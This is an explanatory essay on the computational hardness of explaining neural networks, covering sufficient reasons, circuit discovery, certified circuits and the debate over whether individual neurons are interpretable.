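Katz and colleagues presented their hardness result alongside Reluplex, a program that verifies real networks. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex starts from values that may break the rules for some ReLUs and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. The worst-case theorem doesn't determine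 how far this success extends to other trained networks, so that has to be tested.

### Sufficient reasons

Verification covers many inputs at once, but people often want an explanation of one decision. In an example from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), a journal uses a program to screen submissions. The editor tells an author that the paper was rejected because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that these two features would get any paper rejected. This is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are.

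The small network with output A − B gives 1 when at least one of its two inputs is on. If both inputs are on, "x₁ is on" is a sufficient reason for the output, and so is "x₂ is on". If both are off, a sufficient reason must include both values. The full list of input values is always a sufficient reason, but it is uninformative, so researchers look for small ones.

Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model with on-off inputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A decision diagram is a flow chart in which each step tests one input and no path tests the same input twice; decision trees are a special case. The third is a multilayer network of ReLUs.

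| Question about one output | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

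The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula, and theorists believe it to be harder than Σ₂ᵖ.

The third question is easy to answer for linear models because their inputs can be ranked by how much they support the answer. Suppose a model answers yes if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ is at least 4, and the input is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1. The value of x₂ supports the answer most, followed by x₃, while x₁ = 0 works against it. Fixing x₂ alone guarantees a sum of only 3, but fixing x₂ and x₃ guarantees 5, so these two form the smallest sufficient reason. In a network, no such ranking exists because what one input contributes depends on the others. Finding the smallest sufficient reason then requires searching through sets of inputs, and checking whether a given set is sufficient is itself coNP-complete.

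A model can be hard to analyze in this sense without being obscure, as the results for decision trees show. Anyone can follow a tree from the top to its answer, and the values checked along the way are a sufficient reason for that answer, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

Multilayer networks are hardest, or tied for hardest, on every question, which agrees with what practitioners already believed. Whether linear models or decision diagrams are harder depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also found, though the table doesn't show it, that a fast algorithm can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks. This is because an estimate within, say, 10% of the truth is zero only when the truth is zero, so it would settle whether the network ever outputs yes. Under a further unproved assumption,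 finding a change that flips the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, when difficulty is measured on a finer scale that treats the number of changed inputs as small.

### One output or all of them

A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values always settle the output. For the network A − B it consists of both inputs, since knowing that x₁ is off leaves the output open. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proved that the smallest global sufficient reason is often easier to find than the smallest one for a single assignment of input values, even though the global one must hold for every assignment. For networks, the problem goes from Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a single assignment to coNP-complete globally, and for decision diagrams it goes from NP-complete to polynomial. The global problem is harder only for linear models,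 where it goes from polynomial to coNP-complete.

The drop occurs because a single output can have a huge number of equally good reasons, while a global reason that contains nothing superfluous is unique. For example, if a network outputs the majority value of 101 inputs and all of them are on, any 51 are enough to determine the output, which gives about 2 × 10²⁹ smallest reasons.

To see why, suppose that S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and that two inputs, u and v, agree wherever S and T overlap. A hybrid that copies u on S and v everywhere else has the same output as u, because it agrees with u on S. It also agrees with v on T, so it has the same output as v. Hence u and v have the same output, and the overlap of S and T is itself a global sufficient reason. Shrinking in this way always leads to the same set, which contains exactly the input features that can affect the output.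 A verifier can find this set by testing the features one at a time, without searching through combinations.

Linear models lose their advantage because the ranking works only for a given input. In a model with whole-number weights and threshold T, an input variable with weight 1 can affect the output only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T − 1. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

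The easier global question may also have a less useful answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) points out that a global reason can leave out an input only if that input never matters, so it often includes nearly every input.

Uniqueness also depends on allowing every combination of input values. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) describes a controller with two hazard sensors that are always both on or both off. Either sensor alone determines the right action, so there are two smallest sufficient sets. The proof of uniqueness relies on a hybrid input, which may be a combination that never occurs. Simas proves that when a circuit specifies which combinations can occur, finding a sufficient set within a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete again. Photographs and sentences are also a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels and words, so the global advantage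 may disappear for networks that process images or text.

### Simple parts, hard wholes

One response to these results is to build models from parts that people can understand. For example, the widely used random forest is an ensemble, a model that combines the votes of several smaller models, in this case decision trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an ensemble of trees or linear models is generally as hard as explaining a neural network. Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if each model in the ensemble has a small fixed size.

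The formula from the start of this section shows how tiny trees can produce this. A tree with three questions can check one clause. Suppose an ensemble has one such tree for each of the m clauses, plus m − 1 trees that always vote no. The majority vote is yes exactly when all m clauses hold, so deciding whether any input makes the ensemble output yes is the satisfiability problem.

Checking a sufficient reason is easier with a few large trees than with many small ones. Bassan and colleagues can do it in roughly mᵏ steps for k trees with m leaves (end points) each. That is a million steps for three trees with 100 leaves each, and 10²⁰⁰ for a hundred such trees. With linear models, the check is already intractable for two. If one votes yes when a weighted total is at least T and the other when it is at most T, both vote yes only if the total is exactly T, which is the adding-up problem again.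 Finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete with five linear models.

Additive models avoid some of this by computing a separate part for each input and adding the results. People regard them as interpretable because each part depends on one number and can be drawn as a curve. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, showed that the difficulty depends on the type of curve and the values the inputs can take. If every input has a few possible values, such as age bands, a computer can tabulate each part, whatever its form, find its lowest and highest values, and then rank the inputs as in a linear model. If the inputs vary continuously, this still works for splines, which are curves pieced together from simple polynomials, but when the parts are neural networks, even checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. This is because the digits of a single real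 number can hold many on-off values, so a network with one input can encode a problem with many variables.

Two common engineering steps can make these questions easier. One is dividing a continuous input into bands, which turns the problem back into the tabulated case. The other is storing the model's weights with few digits. When the inputs have few possible values, the time needed to count the input settings that preserve a decision grows with the numerical size of the weights, so using few digits keeps that time manageable. The explanation is then exact for the simplified model, which may differ from the original.

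*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical method for finding a smallest sufficient reason in additive models made of neural networks, for changes within a given distance of the input. The method first uses a verifier to bound how far each part could push the total towards the opposite decision, and sorts the inputs by these bounds. It then finds the cut-off in the sorted list by binary search, which takes about ten more verifier calls for 1,000 inputs. Known methods for ordinary networks may need exponentially many calls. Each call can itself be hard in the worst case, but the preparatory ones concern small networks with a single input. Bassan and colleagues also warn against judging additive models by their plotted curves, because a plot joins sampled points and can miss a narrow dip deep enough to reverse the decision.

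### Which approximations survive

The theorems about sufficient reasons concern the worst case and reasons that hold with certainty, and the hardest cases also require the smallest possible set. Finding a sufficient reason takes much less computation if it doesn't have to be the smallest. An algorithm can start with all n inputs and try dropping them one at a time, calling a verifier after each attempt to check whether the rest still suffice. This takes n calls and leaves a reason from which no input can be removed, though a different order might have led to a much shorter one.

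Another option is to accept a reason that fixes the output with high probability, say 95%, when the remaining inputs are random. In theory, this makes the problem harder. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that deciding whether such a reason of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains Σ₂ᵖ. Part of the difficulty comes from borderline cases, in which the true probability is extremely close to 95%. Random sampling is enough if we only need to tell reasons that work 95% of the time from those that work at most 90% of the time. By a standard bound, about 5,500 samples keep the chance of error below one in a thousand, however large the network is.

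Sampling makes a proposed reason easy to check, but finding a short one remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, even with the gap between 90% and 95%, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set of inputs within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest unless P equals NP. Here d is the number of inputs and α is any fixed number above zero. Listing all the inputs is already within a factor of d, so a guarantee that covers every case can hardly improve on listing them all.

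An algorithm can do better if it doesn't have to succeed in every case. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) describes an algorithm that builds up a reason by repeatedly adding the input that most stabilizes the output against random changes. According to *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), the number of model runs this algorithm needs is polynomial in the number of inputs, the length of the short reasons that exist and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. The guarantee is for inputs drawn uniformly at random. For an image classifier, such inputs look like static, so the guarantee has little bearing on photographs.

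Another way to make the problem tractable is to average over a dataset. In the earlier network A − B, the output is 1 when x₁ is on and x₂ is off. With nothing fixed, a random input gives the same output three times out of four. Fixing x₂ at its actual value, off, lowers this to one in two. Fixing another input can thus make a local reason worse, so step-by-step methods fail. Averaged over all four inputs, however, fixing x₂ raises the chance of agreement from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues prove that such averages never fall as inputs are added, and that they have further regularities that suit greedy algorithms. For a fixed dataset, a fast algorithm can therefore find a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, even for neural networks. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor for local reasons.

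But the result covers only the dataset, and Simas measured how much this can matter. He tested a classifier of handwritten digits that receives each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction, but 15 were needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two inputs that receive different predictions even though they differ only in blocks the smaller set leaves out. The classifier was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so Simas could compare boxes instead of checking every input. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions, one for each possible list of active neurons, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

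## Intractability: finding the circuits inside a network

The hardness results so far concern which inputs lead to which outputs. Researchers who study mechanisms want to know which neurons produce a given behaviour. They hope that a small circuit accounts for most of the behaviour, so that a person can study it and ignore the rest of the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that most versions of the problem of finding such circuits are intractable.

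### Circuits in a network with four neurons

A new example shows the different kinds of circuit. It has two on-off inputs and four neurons:

A = x₁, B = x₁, C = x₂, D = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 1 if 2A + B + C − D is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. It equals x₁ for all four combinations of inputs. When both inputs are on, every neuron has the value 1 and the total is 3.

A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are set to zero. With both inputs on, A alone is sufficient, because 2A is 2. B and C together are also sufficient. Adding D to A lowers the total to 1, so A and D together are not sufficient. Adding a neuron to a sufficient circuit can therefore make it insufficient.

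A sufficient circuit is minimal if removing any neuron or group of neurons makes it insufficient. Both {A} and {B, C} are minimal, though only {A} has the smallest possible size. A circuit is necessary if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. {A} is not necessary, because it shares no neuron with {B, C}, but {A, B} and {A, C} are.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, since some neurons may never have that value in normal use. Researchers therefore also use patching, in which the neurons outside the circuit keep the values they have on some other input. Suppose x₁ is off and x₂ is on, so only C is active and the output is 0. If a researcher gives B the value it has when both inputs are on, the total rises to 2 and the output becomes 1. B is then a patched circuit for that output, even though B alone is not sufficient.

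Like other explanations, a circuit can be local or global. {A} is global because it is sufficient for all inputs. {B, C} is only local, as it works when both inputs are on but fails when only x₁ is on. In that case C is 0 and the total is 1.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A network with four neurons has only 16 possible circuits, but each additional neuron doubles the number. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard, since an algorithm may solve it quickly without checking most of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that for many questions about circuits in multilayer ReLU networks, no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

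| Question about a network | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a patched circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
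| How many sufficient circuits have at most k neurons? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The proof for sufficient circuits starts from the clique problem. An example is deciding, from a list of who knows whom, whether there are 50 people who all know each other. The problem is NP-complete when the group size can be any number.

The proof turns the list into a network with a single on-off input neuron. Each person has a neuron that copies the input, and each pair of acquaintances has a neuron that is active only if both people's neurons are. The output is 1 if at least 1,225 pair neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among 50 people. When the input is on, all the person and pair neurons are active, so the output is 1 as long as the list has at least 1,225 pairs of acquaintances.

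Suppose a sufficient circuit can have at most 1,277 neurons. It needs the input and output neurons, plus 1,225 acquaintance neurons to reach the threshold, which leaves 50 for people. Fifty people include 1,225 pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other, so the circuit exists exactly when such a group does.

This network has only two possible inputs, and its output copies the input. Running it twice answers every question about its behaviour, so the content premise, which requires such answers, is easy to satisfy here. Finding the network's smallest sufficient circuit is still NP-hard. Finding circuits is therefore a separate difficulty from answering questions about behaviour, and a network can have either difficulty without the other.

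Checking a proposed circuit on a single input takes one run, so the local problem is in NP, and a computer can quickly translate it into a logical formula for a satisfiability solver. The global problem asks whether some k neurons reproduce the network on all inputs, generalizing the earlier question about ten neurons. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so no such quick translation exists unless Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than NP.

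The problem stays hard even in shallow networks. The acquaintance network has two layers between input and output, and all its connection weights are 0 or 1. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when a particular quantity is small. For example, an algorithm that takes 2ᵈ × n² steps on a network with n neurons and depth d would be fast for any shallow network. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Adolfi and colleagues show that no algorithm of this kind exists for finding sufficient circuits, even if the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the requested circuit are all small. Someone who wants a circuit of ten neurons from a network of 10,000 may have to search a large fraction of the 3 × 10³³ possible sets of ten.

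Several kinds of approximation fail as well. Under standard assumptions, no fast method always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, and none can come as close as one likes in percentage terms. The paper also rules out fast methods that are wrong in only a few cases, fast methods that are right with high probability, and methods that are always right and usually fast. These results don't rule out a fast method that always finds a sufficient circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size. For necessary circuits, the proofs rule out such a method for any fixed factor.

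The counting problem matters because the number of good circuits affects how likely a search is to find one. But if there are many, they may be competing explanations of the same behaviour, and the researcher has to choose among them.

### Questions with fast answers

Every neuron in a minimal circuit is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit stops working without it. Adolfi and colleagues relax this requirement by defining a quasi-minimal circuit as a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point. It may contain any number of superfluous neurons. A simple search can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input.

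1. Put the neurons in some order. Consider the series of circuits that starts with the whole network and loses one more neuron at each step, until none is left.
2. The first circuit in the series gives the right output, because it is the whole network. The last is empty, and the method assumes that it gives a wrong output.
3. Test the circuit halfway along. If its output is right, continue with the second half of the series, and otherwise with the first half.
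4. Stop when only two neighbouring circuits remain, one right and one wrong. They differ by a single neuron. The right one is the quasi-minimal circuit, and that neuron is its breaking point.

The output may switch between right and wrong many times along the series. The search still works because it always keeps a circuit with the right output at one end of its range and a circuit with the wrong output at the other. It needs only about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons.

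The result depends heavily on the order in which the search removes neurons. In the four-neuron example with both inputs on, the order D, C, B, A leads to {A}, the smallest sufficient circuit. With the order A, B, C, D, the first removal leaves a total of 1, so the search returns the whole network with A as its breaking point. That answer is correct but reveals little about how the network works. The researcher can use weights or gradients to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the output and remove the least important neurons first, but this guarantees nothing about the circuit's size.

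A similar search finds quasi-minimal patched circuits. Whether either kind can be found quickly for all inputs is an open question.

A computer can also quickly find which neurons respond to a concept. Given some pictures with dogs and some without, it runs the network on all of them and lists the neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every dog picture and stays below it on every other picture. It can then quickly check whether silencing those neurons changes the output. The answer covers only those pictures, so a neuron on the list might respond to something else the dog pictures happen to share, such as grass.

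A behaviour is robust if it survives the loss of any k neurons from a given set. Checking this is coNP-complete in general, but the running time is exponential only in the size of the set. A set of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, which is manageable. In the four-neuron example with both inputs on, the output survives the loss of any one of B, C and D, but not the loss of both B and C, because A and D alone give a total of 1. Checking all inputs is feasible if the network also has few inputs.

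### Why automated discovery partly works

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm that goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the behaviour being studied. This and similar algorithms have found interesting circuits in language models, but the circuits often contain unnecessary parts, and their quality varies widely between tasks. Some circuits, known as interpretability illusions, reproduce the model's behaviour on the test data but fail on other inputs.

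Adolfi and colleagues use their results to explain this mixed record. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard. However, removing components one by one is a good way to find quasi-minimal circuits, which, like minimal ones, reproduce the behaviour and contain at least one neuron that is needed for it. The superfluous parts are also expected, because a quasi-minimal circuit can have many. The paper partly explains the illusions by the gap in complexity between the local problem, which is NP-complete, and the global one, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

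The account of superfluous parts is plausible, but illusions can arise without computational hardness. Someone who tests the four-neuron network only with both inputs on will find that {B, C} is faithful, and will be wrong about the case where only x₁ is on. The network is small enough to search by hand, so the mistake comes from too little evidence, the problem Arvan described for tests of whole models. Hardness matters only when the tester wants to cover all inputs and there are too many to try.

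The theorems also do not rule out a practical method, because the hardness proofs for minimal circuits apply only when the circuit's size is limited. Adolfi and colleagues list as an open problem whether a fast method can find a minimal circuit with no limit on its size, even for one input.

### From the theorems to practice

The theorems treat single neurons as the units of a circuit. Many researchers use larger units, such as attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which still allow about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits, so larger units don't remove the problem unless there are only a few dozen of them. Another drawback of larger units is that a single head or layer may do several things at once. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results apply to circuits of neurons in transformers,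 since a transformer contains multilayer networks of the kind they studied.

The requirement of exact agreement is easier to question, because in practice researchers accept a circuit that recovers most of a model's preference for the right answer. With that tolerance, the question about the acquaintance network would become whether *most* members of some group of 50 people know each other. The proof doesn't cover that question, though it may well be hard too. The paper lists approximate agreement on the output as a direction for further work.

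Size is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. The description of the acquaintance network a few paragraphs ago completely explains its mechanism, including what each neuron does. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit would add the names of 50 people who all know each other, which has little to do with how the network works. Likewise, {A} is the smallest circuit in the four-neuron network, but it leaves out B, C and D. If A fails while both inputs are on, the network's output depends on the net effect of those three. A small circuit is easier to study, but the smallest one needn't be the best explanation, so a researcher who cannot find it may lose very little.

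The authors say their results should not stop people from trying to interpret networks. They accept that training might produce networks in which good circuits are easy to find, although they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

### Circuits that come with a guarantee

Two papers from 2026 present methods that find circuits and prove something about them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, guarantee that a circuit is faithful on every input within a small distance of given examples, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input. A verifier, a program of the same family as Reluplex, must then prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a fixed tolerance anywhere in the region. A second version of the guarantee covers patching. Standard methods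 replace the values outside the circuit with zeros or averages, while this version lets them take any value they could have for inputs in a region.

The familiar algorithm removes components one at a time and calls the verifier after each attempt. Hadad and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers from an annual competition for verifiers. The components were neurons in the classifiers for handwritten digits and, in the rest, filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. The table compares their circuits with those the same algorithm finds when it only tests sample inputs.

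| Images | Average size, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Average size, with proof | Time per circuit, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
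| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Sampling, the usual method, took less than a second in each case, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits hold throughout the region and are only slightly larger. So on these networks, sampling accepted circuits that a few more components would have made reliable.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish further degrees of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. An algorithm can find such a circuit by going through the components repeatedly, removing each one the circuit works without, until every remaining component is needed. This takes at most about n² calls to the verifier for n components. But a locally minimal circuit can still contain components that could be removed together. Suppose that a circuit outputs 1 when an odd number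 of its components are 1, and that one component copies x₂ while two others copy x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing only one of those copies breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

This trap disappears if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Under zero patching, adding components can do this, as with A and D. Hadad and colleagues prove that it can't happen if the circuit has to satisfy both guarantees at once, the patching region includes the input region, and every combination of values that the components can take individually counts as possible. Under these conditions, the simple one-pass algorithm always ends with a minimal circuit.

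Under the same condition, they can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for small groups of components such that every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group. A faithful circuit is then at least as large as the smallest set that includes a component from each group. Finding that set is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it. In some runs, the one-pass algorithm's circuit was the same size as that set, so no smaller faithful circuit exists. The worst-case theorem doesn't rule out such results on particular networks.

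Every step depends on a verifier, but verification is itself NP-complete, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models. The guarantee also covers only inputs in the neighbourhood of the chosen examples.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) covers larger networks, including the image classifier ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small, but offers a different guarantee. Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples of some concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and swapping a few photographs can change the circuit a great deal. The paper's method certifies that such small changes won't alter the circuit. It runs an existing discovery algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps a component only if the algorithm selects it nearly every time. A formula then gives the number of examples one could add, remove or replace without changing the certified components,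 with 99.9% confidence. Because the runs can share most of their computation, the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single run.

For images, the standard setting deletes each example with probability 0.6 and requires a component to appear in more than 95% of the runs. This protects against only one change to the dataset. Deleting 90% of the examples would protect against five changes, but would leave the discovery algorithm with few examples to work with. With larger datasets, the protection extends to as many as 59 changes.

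A stable circuit need not be faithful to the network. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 recognized their own class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the figures were 94%, 60% and 7%. Anani and colleagues present this as a success, and the certified circuits do seem to capture the concept better. For digital watches, certification dropped neurons that respond to hands and wrists. But a circuit that gets 94% right where the network gets 7% right does not reproduce the network's behaviour. The measure also tests each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that assigned every image to that class would score 100%.

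The results for GPT-2 Small are easier to interpret because the certified circuits matched the full model's perfect accuracy on three standard tasks. They had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the uncertified circuits.

### Faithful circuits that mix mechanisms

Even a circuit that is faithful on all the relevant inputs may not describe a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They applied a standard method to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The method estimates how much each connection between components affects the output, averages the estimates over the dataset and keeps the top 5% of connections. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no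 better than a model with the whole circuit disabled.

The circuit from the addition examples scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. The circuit from the box examples scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms. A circuit from an equal mixture of the examples scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two circuits.

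Even what looks like one task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote different versions of four common tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one version works on another. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three language models. Both circuits worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that question and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

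The seven pairs are good evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 are harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other. For example, adding three numbers may require everything that adding two does, plus something more.

Even a fast way to compute the smallest faithful circuit would not solve this problem. If the model handles two kinds of examples in a dataset differently, every faithful circuit, including the smallest, has to cover both kinds.

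Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples for which similar connections matter, then finding a circuit for each group. Their method perfectly separated the deliberately mixed tasks. It also largely separated the two versions in the seven pairs where neither version's circuit worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, the circuits it found showed no consistently clearer pattern than circuits from random groups. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which a researcher still has to test.

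## Worst-case hardness and the networks that training produces

The hardness proofs for circuits and for sufficient reasons use networks constructed to be hard, such as the one that encodes a list of acquaintances. The transfer premise is that trained networks are no easier, which a worst-case theorem can't establish. If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that every fast method fails on some networks, but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard. For one yes-or-no question about one network, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, and both are fast. Hardness is a property of families of networks, so the transfer premise depends on how often hard cases occur among the networks people train.

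### How satisfiability solvers succeed on an NP-complete problem

Satisfiability shows how much practice can differ from the worst case. A modern solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and adds a new clause when its guesses lead to a contradiction. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or x₃" and "not x₂ or not x₃". If the solver guesses that x₁ is true, the first two clauses force x₂ and x₃ to be true, and the third clause fails. The solver then adds the clause "not x₁" and undoes the guess. In a formula with 300 variables, this clause rules out 2²⁹⁹ assignments. Most conflicts involve more variables and so rule out fewer assignments, but a solver can add millions of clauses in a single run.

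Many of the very large formulas that solvers handle come from engineers checking chip designs. The parts of these designs have relatively few connections between them, and setting a small share of a formula's variables often determines most of the others. Researchers have proposed several measures of this structure, but none reliably predicts how long a solver will take.

Random formulas lack such structure. Those with three alternatives per clause are hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where they switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never. Near that ratio, even the best solvers can fail on a formula with a thousand variables.

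Some highly regular formulas are hard too. One family states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting these formulas with the kind of step that standard solvers use takes an exponentially long proof, so a few dozen pigeons are enough to stall such a solver. A person can see immediately that the claim is false by counting the pigeons and the holes. The difficulty depends on the method as well as the formula, and the right concept, in this case counting, can remove it.

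Results about chips and random formulas don't apply directly to trained networks, because a trained network is neither an engineer's design nor a random object.

### What would make a trained network easy or hard

Sparsity would make a network easier to interpret, because if only 20 neurons matter for some behaviour, a computer can test every combination of them. Modularity would help even more. Testing ten independent groups of 20 neurons takes about ten million tests, while 200 neurons that all interact have about 10⁶⁰ combinations. A network might also reuse the same mechanism in many places, so a researcher would have to work it out only once.

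Redundancy can mislead a researcher who tests neurons one at a time. If either of two neurons can do a job alone, switching off one changes nothing, so the researcher will conclude that neither matters. Memorised exceptions lengthen any accurate description of a network, just as "add -ed" covers most English past tenses but "went" needs its own entry. If each unit takes part in several unrelated computations, a researcher can't study one computation without the others. These obstacles can all arise by accident in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can also deliberately build a network with a property that no feasible inspection reveals.

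### The dispute over tangled neurons

For several years most researchers thought that individual neurons were hard to interpret because many seemed to have several unrelated jobs. They called such neurons polysemantic, and a famous one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and lets unrelated concepts share them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explained that if an interpretable feature combines a very large number of neurons, a circuit built from neurons tends to be intractably large or to mix several mechanisms. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations in units that were easier to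 interpret, and studied those units instead.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped produce the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. He now thinks that the cat and car neuron detected a V shape shared by both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, 99% to 100% of them were.

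For language models, Cammarata's evidence comes from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in that model can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by the project's most generous measure.

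The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job with an offshoot, but a stricter judge would count two. The figure also depends on the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough indication and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

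The 90% figure would be easier to interpret if the same procedure were also run on an untrained network as a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. If the untrained network gave a similar figure, we would learn little from the 90% about what training does.

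Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements about meaning. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero on every token, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about a particular topic, such as Colorado, rarely resembles random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and filled in values that a model guessed from the description. In the range where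 the neuron fires strongly, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

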